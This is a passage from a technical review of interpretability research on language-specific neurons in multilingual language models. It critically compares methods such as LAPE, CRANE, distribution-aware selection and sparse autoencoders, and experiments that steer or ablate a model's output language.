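Gurgurov's team had a similar difficulty when they tried to find out which language a model falls back on. They asked 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons for one major language after another. Setting the neurons to zero didn't have the effect they needed, so they set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model.

With its English neurons switched off, Llama gave a few answers in Spanish, French or Russian. When the team also suppressed the French neurons, the answers that changed language were mostly in Russian. When they suppressed the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons as well, answers in Russian, Arabic and Chinese became more common. Some answers stayed in English throughout.

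The team interprets this as an internal order of fallback languages. But Swish never outputs less than about −0.28, so if they set its output to −1, they used a value the model never produces by itself. A value of −1 also reverses what the neuron normally adds when it's active. The experiment may therefore show which language the model switches to when it is pushed away from English, which could differ from the language it would use if the English neurons were missing.

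### Changing the default language

The interventions so far mostly override the language the question suggests. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) wanted to change the language a model uses when the prompt gives little indication of which to use. They used their method, Neural FOXP2, named after a gene involved in human speech, to make Hindi or Spanish the default in LLaMA-3 8B.

They argue that single neurons mix too many features to be safe targets, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and edited its features instead. They call these features "language neurons", but they aren't neurons in the usual sense. For Hindi, they looked for features that were more active on Hindi sentences than on English sentences with the same meaning, and that made Hindi tokens more likely at the start of the answer when turned up. They then calculated the main directions in which these features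 change between English and Hindi. While the model runs, the method pushes the features along those directions and subtracts part of the pattern associated with English.

The table gives the score from a language-identification program for the beginning of the output, and the change in performance on other tasks.

| Intervention | Hindi | Spanish | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 |
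| Instruction to answer in the language | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Random features | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Selected features without the main directions | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Full method | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 |

The comparison with random features is good evidence that the choice of features matters, but it's much less clear that the method beats simpler alternatives. A score of 0.36 after an explicit instruction to answer in Hindi is surprisingly low, and a model trained to follow instructions would probably do much better. The caption of the results table mentions a comparison with LAPE-style steering, but the table has no row for it, so the paper's main results don't show that editing features works better than editing neurons.

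The abstract also states that the method improves translation, question answering and other tasks in Hindi and Spanish, but the table shows a slightly lower task score. Saha and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of limitations, where they separate the language a model starts in from how well it uses that language, since a model could produce Hindi tokens from the first word and still write bad Hindi.

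### Whether turning neurons up improves performance

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether language neurons can help a model apply a skill learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them on it in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it finds the answer to a question in a passage. During the test, the team replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with activation statistics from Wikipedia text, such as the average or the 90th percentile.

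On XNLI, the largest gain in any combination of model, language and setting was 0.6 percentage points, for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo (from 80.5 to 81.1). This came from setting neurons chosen by an alternative selection method to their 90th-percentile activations. Setting the same neurons to their average activations lowered accuracy to 67.4.

Results on XQuAD were more erratic. In Llama 3.1, the share of Chinese answers that matched exactly rose from 56 to 61 per cent when the alternative neurons were set to their average, but fell to 10 per cent when the LAPE neurons were set to theirs, and to 3 per cent when the LAPE neurons were set to their 90th percentile. At that last setting, F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell only from 77.5 to 56.1. The model was evidently still finding roughly the right part of the passage but rarely giving the exact answer.

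The team also trained the language neurons themselves, again without improvement. Training ten random neurons per layer gave almost the same results. These results are weak evidence about the neurons, because the attention layers were learning the task in every version.

Gurgurov and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They added activations while the model did XNLI, XQuAD, translation and multiple-choice reading comprehension, and report modest gains of up to 10 to 20 per cent for some languages and little change for most others. They attribute the disagreement to their wider range of languages, to addition being less disruptive than replacement, and to not having trained the models on the tasks.

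The lack of training probably matters most, because it gave the two teams very different baseline scores. After Mondal's English training, Llama 3.1 scored 80.5 per cent on XNLI in Vietnamese, 75.0 in Hindi and 70.0 in Urdu. Gurgurov's team used the model without this training and started from 35.8, 28.9 and 13.0. Guessing among three options gives about 33 per cent, so at 13 per cent the model probably often failed to name a valid option. Hindi and Urdu also improved disproportionately when the team turned up the neurons of almost any language. An intervention can raise such low scores by making the model answer in the right format. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that language neurons improve reasoning.

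Rahmanisa and colleagues found that turning up the neurons for the language of the test changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points across six models and three tests of knowledge and common sense. Turning up another language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points on XWinograd, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to. This difference would make sense if a question already activates the neurons for its own language. Turning up the Italian neurons for an Italian question would then have little effect, while turning up the Russian ones would interfere.

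### Why control of the language doesn't bring skill

Most of these interventions make the same change for every question. They can push a model towards Urdu, but they add no information about whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a constant can therefore help only if something else was hurting the model's performance, such as a tendency to answer in the wrong language. Replacing activations with a constant can also remove information the model was using. Mondal and colleagues explain their results this way, suspecting that language neurons are polysemantic and also take part in the task.

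The translation experiment by Rahmanisa and colleagues separates language choice from translation skill particularly well. They asked for translations from English with two prompts. One named the target language, and the other only asked for a translation "into the target language", with no indication of which language that was. The table shows BLEU scores for the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs-v3. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

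| Target language | Named in prompt | Named, neurons turned up | Not named | Not named, neurons turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Portuguese | 31.0 | 31.2 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Swahili | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

When the prompt doesn't name the language, turning up the French neurons raises the translation score from almost zero to 25. The model could already translate into French, and turning up the neurons supplied the missing instruction. When the prompt does name French, the same change lowers the score slightly. The model translates badly into Swahili even with a clear prompt, and turning up the neurons doesn't help because the model lacks knowledge of Swahili. Naming the language works better than turning up its neurons in all four cases.

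The type of task matters for ablation too. Mondal and colleagues found that zeroing the LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 raised perplexity but lowered XNLI accuracy by at most 1.5 points. They suggest that setting a neuron to zero may not truly deactivate it. But zeroing the same neurons lowered exact matches on XQuAD from 38 to 23 per cent in Hindi and from 56 to 33 per cent in Chinese, so it clearly had an effect. A simpler explanation is that XNLI only requires the model to choose one of three labels, which it can do without writing any Hindi.

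### Using shared neurons to choose a bridge language

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) respond to this negative result in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* by asking whether neurons that languages share might be more useful. Their method, BridgeX-ICL, uses these neurons to choose a bridge language, without changing any activations. They then prompt the model to use that language as an intermediate step. When LLaMA 3 translated single words from Arabic to Hebrew, for example, suggesting English as a bridge raised accuracy from 47.0 to 64.5 per cent.

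To choose the bridge, the method finds the neurons that are most often active in both the source and the target language. It then measures how strongly their activations depend on the activations of neurons specific to each candidate language. It does this only in the middle layers, where the team thinks the model processes meaning. The candidates were English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Compared with using no bridge, the method improved word translation by an average of 6.02 percentage points and reading comprehension by 5.25 over 15 language pairs and two models, LLaMA 3 and Mistral 7B.

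However, the method chose English for 9 of the 15 pairs in LLaMA 3, and always using English works about as well. English can serve as a bridge in the 12 pairs that don't already include it. The paper's figures for word translation in these pairs give the following average gains:

| Bridge | LLaMA 3 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from neurons | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Always English | 8.9 | 5.0 |

In LLaMA 3, the neuron-based method selected a language other than English for three language pairs, all with Indonesian as the source, and the selected language did better than English each time. This is promising, but in Mistral the method did worse on average than using English.

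The word lists may also favour English as a bridge, because the team built them by joining each language's dictionary to English. Two words are paired only if they share an English translation, which is the same route an English bridge takes. The reading comprehension test doesn't have this problem, but there the team mainly compares using a bridge with using none. That comparison doesn't show whether consulting the neurons is better than simply choosing English.

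## Whether activation scores pick out the neurons a language depends on

LAPE shows how often a neuron is active on French text, but not whether the model needs that neuron to process French. Later layers may cancel what the neuron adds, or other neurons may do the same job. Tang and colleagues tested their selection by ablation, but they removed a language's neurons all at once, and removing a group can cause damage even if most of the neurons in it do nothing.

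In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) raise this objection and instead select neurons by their effect on the output. Other 2026 papers look at how strongly each neuron responds, rewrite text in another alphabet, or investigate whether school subjects, like languages, have their own neurons.

### What LAPE leaves out

LAPE checks only whether an activation is above zero, so it misses differences in strength. If a neuron's activation stays around 3 on Spanish text and around 1 on text in six other languages, one could identify Spanish from this neuron alone. But the neuron is positive on every token, so LAPE gives it the worst possible score, 1.95. LAPE also misses neurons that are silent in only one language, which Kojima and colleagues' ranking can find.

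Even the sign of a neuron's activation is informative about language only because Tang's team recorded the gate value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares this value in Llama-3.1-8B with the full product of gate and linear value, which is what the neuron contributes. The gate value is positive on about 25 per cent of tokens, with the share varying between languages. The full product is positive on almost exactly 50 per cent of tokens in every layer, so its sign carries very little information about the language. When the researchers selected neurons by the full product instead of the gate value, LAPE's selectivity, measured as the average damage to the target languages divided by the average damage to the others, fell from 22.8 to 4.5.

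LAPE's two cutoffs are also conventions, since no obvious point separates language neurons from ordinary ones. The activity threshold for LLaMA-2 70B excludes a neuron active on 51 per cent of Vietnamese tokens but admits one active on 52 per cent. Tang's team kept the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of neurons, but *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps 5 per cent. When Gurgurov and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B to answer in another language, each additional 1 per cent of neurons raised the success rate, by 5.7 points at first and 0.8 at the end.

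Finally, the entropy formula ignores how closely languages are related. A neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese scores the same as one shared by Chinese and Spanish, and a neuron for a whole family of related languages may miss the cutoff.

### Selecting neurons by relevance

CRANE uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output score and works backwards. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays constant from layer to layer. If one neuron contributed 4 to a unit and another contributed 2, the first receives two-thirds of that unit's relevance. Unlike an activation, relevance reflects a neuron's output weights and what later layers do with its output.

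Le and Li computed each neuron's relevance over many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, then selected neurons whose relevance values had high kurtosis for one language and low kurtosis for the others. This criterion is hard to justify, because high kurtosis means that a neuron matters a great deal for a few texts and little for the rest. A neuron that was equally important for every Chinese text would have low kurtosis, so CRANE would not select it.

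The researchers set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 7B and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language: MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese. As controls, they zeroed the same number of random neurons and of LAPE neurons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
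| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, as many as for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, as many as for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

CRANE clearly finds neurons that matter. The LAPE neurons moved no score by more than 1.2 points, which is less than random neurons did.

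It's much less clear that CRANE's neurons are specific to a language. All three tests have four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Zeroing the English neurons removed about half of the model's margin over guessing in English, but about 70 per cent of it in Chinese and 75 per cent in Vietnamese. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons pushed the Vietnamese score below 25 per cent, but also lowered the English score by 10.6 points. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score less than zeroing random neurons did.

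Le and Li summarise each result with a score that combines two fractions,

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{worst other}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\text{original score}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy. The score is their harmonic mean. For the Vietnamese neurons, the drops of 14.9 and 10.6 points give $P = 0.58$ and $R = 0.40$, for a score of 0.47. The score is 0.33 for English and 0.08 for Chinese, where random neurons reach 0.15. Because $R$ rewards any large drop, a method can score fairly well by damaging everything. When GPT-4o graded open-ended English answers, CRANE's English neurons scored 0.53 and random ones 0.44.

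The comparison would be cleaner if the researchers had used Belebele for all three languages. It has the same questions in each, so differences between the tests couldn't affect the result.

### Comparing whole distributions

The distribution-aware method keeps LAPE's focus on activations but uses their full range. For each neuron $j$ and language $k$, it estimates the distribution of activations $p_j^k(v)$ with a histogram, then measures how much the distributions for two languages overlap:

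$$S_j[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_j^k(v),\, p_j^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

The result is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Suppose a neuron's activations fall into three ranges:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| French | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Spanish | 5% | 35% | 60% |

The overlap between English and French is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. For English and Spanish it is 0.25, and for French and Spanish it is 0.95.

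The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. In this example, it puts English on its own, which gives a largest overlap of 0.30. Any other split would separate French from Spanish, which overlap more. The method selects the neuron if the largest overlap between the groups is below a threshold (0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B) and labels it with the smaller group. That group can contain several languages, such as Chinese and Japanese. Several other ways to compare distributions select almost the same neurons.

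The researchers used Tang's seven languages and mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. They selected neurons on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language and tested them on separate text. For each target language, they replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other six languages. They then measured the rise in the model's loss in nats, where a rise of 0.69 doubles perplexity.

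In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the selected neurons damaged the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as changing LAPE's neurons when tested on Wikipedia, and 5.4 times as much on a second collection. To check that the size of the shift in activations didn't explain the damage, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

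The choice of intervention matters more. The next table shows how much the loss on the target language rises in Llama-3.1-8B when the neurons are set to zero, as in Tang's experiments, and when they are set to their average activation on the other languages. "DLN" stands for the distribution-aware method's single-language neurons.

| Language | LAPE neurons | Zero | Average | DLN neurons | Zero | Average |
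|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

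With the neurons set to zero, the advantage per neuron falls from 4.9 to about 2.4, and LAPE's larger sets do slightly more damage in total. The paper argues that each method should use the intervention that suits it. That's reasonable, but it means the 4.9 reflects both the choice of neurons and the choice of intervention.

### English neurons that are off in English

The English row accounts for much of the difference. Of the 188 English neurons, 70 per cent have a negative average gate value on English text. Their average is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, so most are off for English and on for the others. They count as English neurons only because the method labels a neuron with the smaller group, and "non-English neurons" would describe them better.

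Setting these neurons to zero barely affects the model's English, because they are already close to zero on English text. Replacing their values with their average on the other languages activates them and makes the model much worse at English. The model's English therefore depends on these neurons staying off, which is a different causal effect from losing a neuron that produces English.

A steering experiment fits this interpretation. The researchers tried to switch the model from English to another language by setting some of its English neurons to the other languages' average and the target language's neurons to their usual level. The switch succeeded 75 per cent of the time with the English neurons that are negative on English, 15 per cent with those that are positive on English, and 1 per cent with LAPE's English neurons. Switching from other languages to English succeeded at least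 96 per cent of the time with the positive neurons and with LAPE's, and 71 per cent with the negative ones.

Neurons of this kind may also explain the Spanish result. The Spanish neurons' average activation on other languages is close to zero, so the two interventions should be nearly the same for most of them. Yet one intervention causes 0.165 nats of damage and the other 1.843. About 2 per cent of these neurons, or a dozen, are off in Spanish, and switching them on may cause most of the extra damage. Changing only those neurons would test this.

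Chinese shows the benefit of grouping languages. The method finds only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and changing them has almost no effect. Another 376 neurons are shared between Chinese and other languages, mostly Japanese. Changing the 232 neurons shared by only Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. This fits Tang's finding that removing LAPE's Chinese neurons also harms Japanese.

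The new method still needs a cutoff because, like LAPE, it doesn't find a natural boundary. In SmolLM3, its selectivity fell from 146 to 69 when the researchers widened the cutoff from the best 1.5 per cent of candidates to the best 5 per cent. LAPE's selectivity fell from 10 to 8 with the same numbers of neurons, so the new method was more selective at every setting.

### Language or writing system

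Hindi and Russian are written in different scripts from English. A neuron that responds to Devanagari, the script of Hindi, could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to the Hindi language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separated script from language by rewriting text in Latin letters.

They took about 1,000 sentences available in many languages and used a transliteration program to romanise those in non-Latin scripts. They then ran LAPE separately on the original and romanised versions in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. If LAPE finds neurons for a language, it should find roughly the same ones for both versions.

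Romanised text mostly didn't select the same neurons as the original script. The overlap, measured as for the transfer neurons, was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the two sets are the same size, about 80 per cent of the neurons change with the script in the smaller model and 60 per cent in the larger one. The romanised text didn't select English neurons either, as its overlap with English was near zero. The team also shuffled the words in each sentence, which keeps the script but destroys the grammar. The overlap was then about 0.60, so only about a quarter of the neurons changed.

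The overlap might be low because the models can't read romanised text, so the team had them translate it into English and scored the translations by their similarity to a reference. For Russian, Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 from the original script and 0.67 from Latin letters, so it understood both. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. Unfamiliarity with romanised text could therefore explain much of the low overlap in Japanese, but it can't explain the low overlap in Russian.

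The design may also exaggerate the role of script, because the team romanised all the non-Latin languages at once. A neuron that responds to Hindi in either script might no longer be selected as specific to Hindi because romanised Urdu or Bengali now activates it too. A more direct test would measure how often the neurons selected on ordinary Hindi are active on romanised Hindi.

Interventions support the idea that script matters. In Llama-3-8B, the team took the neurons that LAPE selected only for Hindi in its own script and replaced their activations with their averages on English. Perplexity on Hindi rose to 7.7 times its original value. Doing the same to the neurons selected for both scripts raised it by only 6 per cent. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the same experiment lowered perplexity by 69 per cent, which the team attributes to the model switching to English. Perplexity is therefore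 an unreliable measure here, but in both models replacing these neurons had a far larger effect than replacing random ones.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the most important neurons are those that persist when the surface form of the text changes. Their Hindi results support this for word order. Zeroing the neurons that persist when words are shuffled nearly tripled the smaller model's perplexity and made it put Latin letters in the middle of Devanagari words. But for script, zeroing the neurons that disappear when the text isn't in Devanagari had the larger effect, as they acknowledge in the appendix.

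Script can't be the whole explanation, since LAPE finds separate neurons for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet. These neurons probably respond to written form more broadly, including spelling and common words. Shuffling matters little, which isn't surprising because LAPE's activity threshold excludes neurons for particular grammatical forms.

### Reading a domain from neurons and removing it through them

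Researchers can often tell what a text is about from a model's activations, but this doesn't mean that a separate group of neurons handles that topic. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested whether domains are decodable, meaning that a classifier can recognise them from the activations, and whether they are detachable, meaning that removing some neurons destroys the model's ability in one domain and leaves its ability in other domains intact.

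They compared four academic subject areas with four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute activation in each domain and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron with no preference among four domains has a 25 per cent share in each.

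None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60 per cent for any subject, such as biology or physics. Yet a linear classifier identified the subject from the activations more than 85 per cent of the time. A classifier can do this without subject-specific neurons by combining slight differences in how thousands of neurons respond to each subject.

Languages and code differed from the subjects. Between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons had a share above 60 per cent. For each domain, the researchers zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference and compared the damage with that from zeroing random neurons. Loss on the target domain rose by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, where the rise multiplies perplexity by about 29. Average changes in the other domains were at most 0.06 nats. The paper's title therefore fits the subjects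 but not the languages, whose neurons can be zeroed with little effect on other domains.

This is strong evidence that some neurons matter almost exclusively for one language. The contrast with subjects is less clear, because the researchers measured languages by the loss on ordinary text and subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Removing a subject's neurons also did up to 2.4 times as much damage to performance on that subject as on the others, so those neurons were slightly specific to their subject. Measuring the loss on biology and physics texts would make the comparison fairer.

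The sets were bound to overlap very little, because Spanish and Chinese have little in common and a neuron can have more than half of its total in only one domain. Adding French or Japanese would make the test harder.

Armstrong and colleagues think a domain gets its own neurons if its training text uses different tokens from the rest. Chinese and English share few tokens, whereas biology and physics texts share many because both are in English. The researchers didn't test this by varying the training data, but it fits what happens when Hindi is romanised, which replaces nearly all of a sentence's tokens.

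Detachable neurons can still affect more than one kind of task. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons. Zeroing the Chinese neurons in Llama lowered accuracy on the same problems by 10 points. The Chinese result could partly be noise because there were only 150 problems, but the code result appeared in all three models.

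### Which of Tang's conclusions survive

Tang and colleagues' central finding, that removing a small set of neurons can impair a model mainly in one language, holds up well. Other teams have reproduced it on newer models with different selection methods and with random controls. But LAPE selects more neurons than it needs to. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE and the distribution-aware method agree on 989 neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with their average over the other languages raised the loss by 0.265 nats on the target language and 0.001 on the others. The 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected, more than three-quarters of its list, did less total damage and were less specific, raising the loss by 0.103 nats on the target language and 0.021 on the others.

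CRANE's results suggest that LLaMA-2 7B can answer multiple-choice questions almost equally well without the neurons that Tang's team called the key to multilingual capabilities, so that description needs qualifying. Disrupting these neurons harms writing more. When the distribution-aware team disrupted LAPE's Japanese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on reading comprehension, where the model only ranks the given answers, and by 23.6 points on mathematics problems, where it writes out its reasoning in Japanese. For Chinese, accuracy fell by 3.3 and 8.0 points. French and Spanish lost no more than 2 points on either task, so the pattern is clear only in the two languages with their own scripts.

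Tang's low count for English is reliable as a count of LAPE neurons, since Rahmanisa and colleagues found that English had the fewest in every model they tested. But it leaves out the neurons that have to stay off. Comparisons between languages may also be fragile. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for language-selective neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons first by activation times gradient, which estimates how much the output would change without the neuron, and then separately by the difference in activation between languages. They found language-specific structure, but the direction of the asymmetry between languages reversed when they switched rankings.

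## Whether language neurons recur across models, and how neurons compare with sparse features

Researchers have found language neurons in several separately trained model families, including LLaMA, BLOOM, Mistral and Qwen. These families evidently develop the same kind of neuron, but when one model has a Chinese neuron, another may have no neuron that responds to the same Chinese tokens. LAPE selects about 1 per cent of the neurons in any model, so finding such a set in two models is weak evidence that the neurons correspond.

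### Neurons for French, non-English text and JavaScript

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues reported neurons in Pythia models that respond to French text. They found these neurons using labelled French text, a method that can show that a model has a French neuron but not that the French neurons of two models respond alike. Gurnee's later comparison of GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds is better evidence of recurrence, because that team selected the neurons that recurred before examining what activated them. These recurring, or "universal", neurons included context neurons for non-English text, which shows that some recurring neurons help distinguish English from other languages.

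The JavaScript neuron in Pythia also has a partner in another model family, but it's a single case.

### From a base model to its chat version

Le and Li tested whether language neurons keep their role when a model receives further training. They took the neurons CRANE had selected in LLaMA-2 7B and, without repeating the selection, zeroed them in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, the version Meta trained to hold conversations. The table shows the chat model's percentage of correct answers on the same multiple-choice tests as before.

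| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| English | 44.2 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Chinese | 46.5 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| Vietnamese | 44.3 | 32.8 | 28.7 |

The Vietnamese neurons kept most of their effect in the chat model. Zeroing them lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points, compared with 14.9 in the base model, and the English score by 2.9 points, compared with 10.6. The set is therefore more specific to Vietnamese in the chat model than in the base model.

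The other two sets had much smaller effects. Zeroing the English neurons lowered the English score by 11.0 points in the base model but only 3.1 in the chat model, and it lowered the Vietnamese score by 7.0. The paper reports no random control for the chat model, and in the base model zeroing random neurons lowered the English score by up to 3.3 points. Only the Vietnamese result clearly shows a language-specific effect transferring.

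Open-ended answers give even more reason to doubt that the English neurons are specific to English. Zeroing them lowered the score GPT-4o gave to Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 3.2, whereas zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered it only to 4.9.

The experiment shows whether researchers can select neurons once and reuse the list after further training, which worked here for one language out of three. Even a perfect transfer wouldn't show that language neurons recur in independent models, because the chat model starts with the base model's weights. The hundredth neuron in a given layer is still the same neuron with slightly different weights.

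### Language neurons in the final layers

In the three instruction-trained models that Armstrong and colleagues studied, the Spanish and Chinese neurons are strongly concentrated in the final layers, while neurons for English and code are spread more evenly. Tang's team had instead found many language neurons at both ends of the network in LLaMA-2, a base model.

Armstrong's team suggest that instruction training causes the difference. In their account, the model learns to handle non-English input in a representation shared by all languages, and only the conversion back into Spanish or Chinese words still needs separate neurons. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, because the models come from different families and were trained differently.

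BLOOM is a problem for this explanation because it's a base model, yet most of its LAPE neurons are in the last few layers. A model can therefore have this profile without instruction training. The two teams also used different scores to select neurons. A fair test would apply one score to the base and instruction-trained versions of the same model.

The agreement between the three models is also weaker evidence of recurrence than it looks. Every language model computes its output tokens at the end, so neurons that promote Chinese tokens are likely to be in late layers whatever else they do. Suppose one model has a neuron for Chinese place names and another for Chinese grammatical particles, while a second model has two neurons that each respond to both. The two models could have identical layer profiles, and zeroing these neurons could do the same damage in each, even though no neuron in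 one closely matches a neuron in the other.

### Neurons for programming languages

Code models provide a real example of similar profiles with different effects. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B. Meta made CodeLlama by training LLaMA-2 further, mainly on code. To make the languages comparable, the researchers selected the same number of neurons for each, about 400 in the main setting.

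In both models, most of the selected neurons were in the first five layers, with a smaller peak about two-thirds of the way through. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers.

The two models nevertheless responded differently when Kargaran's team switched the neurons off. In Llama 3.1, for most languages, perplexity rose mainly in the target language. In CodeLlama the effects were small, and only switching off the English neurons clearly affected the target language more than the others. When the team switched off more than 12,500 neurons, perplexity sometimes rose more in other languages than in the target. The team suspects that training mostly on code led CodeLlama to share neurons between programming languages. Llama 3.1 also had more exclusive neurons in its last layers, which would help explain why its neurons were more specific.

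Even in Llama 3.1, the method didn't isolate neurons for C# and Java well. Both languages closely resemble others, and the model's representations reflect this. The team took programs that each exist in seven languages and measured how often a piece of code was closer to its own translation than to any other piece. C# scored highest overall, with Java and the other C-like languages only slightly behind. LAPE has the same difficulty isolating neurons for related human languages.

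English, on the other hand, was easy to isolate, although it has the fewest LAPE neurons when compared with other human languages. English prose differs greatly from code, so a neuron for ordinary prose probably looks specific to English when the comparison includes no other human language, such as French.

### A direct test of recurrence

Researchers could test recurrence directly by matching neurons between two independently trained multilingual models. They would run both models on the same language-balanced text, compare neuron activations over spans whose boundaries both tokenizers share, and pair neurons that are mutual nearest neighbours. They would then use LAPE to label each model's neurons separately and count the pairs in which both neurons have the same language label.

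Suppose each model has 400,000 neurons, 800 of them specific to French, and 5 per cent of all neurons have a match in the other model. If matching were unrelated to language, about 40 of the first model's French neurons would have a match, and on average 0.08 of those matches would also be French neurons. Even a dozen French–French pairs would therefore be far more than expected by chance.

But such pairs could arise merely because both neurons are active on French. For example, two on/off neurons might each be on for 60 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in six other languages. Even if they activate independently of each other within French, their correlation over the whole text is 0.45, though it is zero on French text alone. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the matching within each language, which would remove pairs that share only a general preference for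 French and leave those that respond to the same French words or constructions.

Le and Li, Armstrong's team and Kargaran's team didn't run this test, since none of them matched neurons between independently trained models. Dravid's theory of competing features predicts that many language neurons would pass it, because knowing the language of a text is very useful for predicting the next token. But LAPE often finds hundreds of neurons per language, and two models could divide the work differently among that many neurons, as Li and colleagues suspected of the face units in AlexNet.

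### How a sparse autoencoder works

If models divide the same features differently among their neurons, a different unit of analysis might reveal the agreement. The most common alternative is a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, write it as

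$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, in which ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder approximates $\mathbf{x}$ from this list. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is one feature's activation, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. For example, if a feature for French has an activation of 4 on one token and a feature for plural nouns has 1.5, with almost all others at zero, the decoder adds 4 times the French direction to 1.5 times the plural direction.

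Training makes the copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{x}$ while allowing only a few active features. The SAEs that the research group EleutherAI published for Llama 3.2 1B enforce this limit by keeping the 32 largest activations and setting the rest to zero. At each layer, they turn a vector of 2,048 numbers into 131,072 features.

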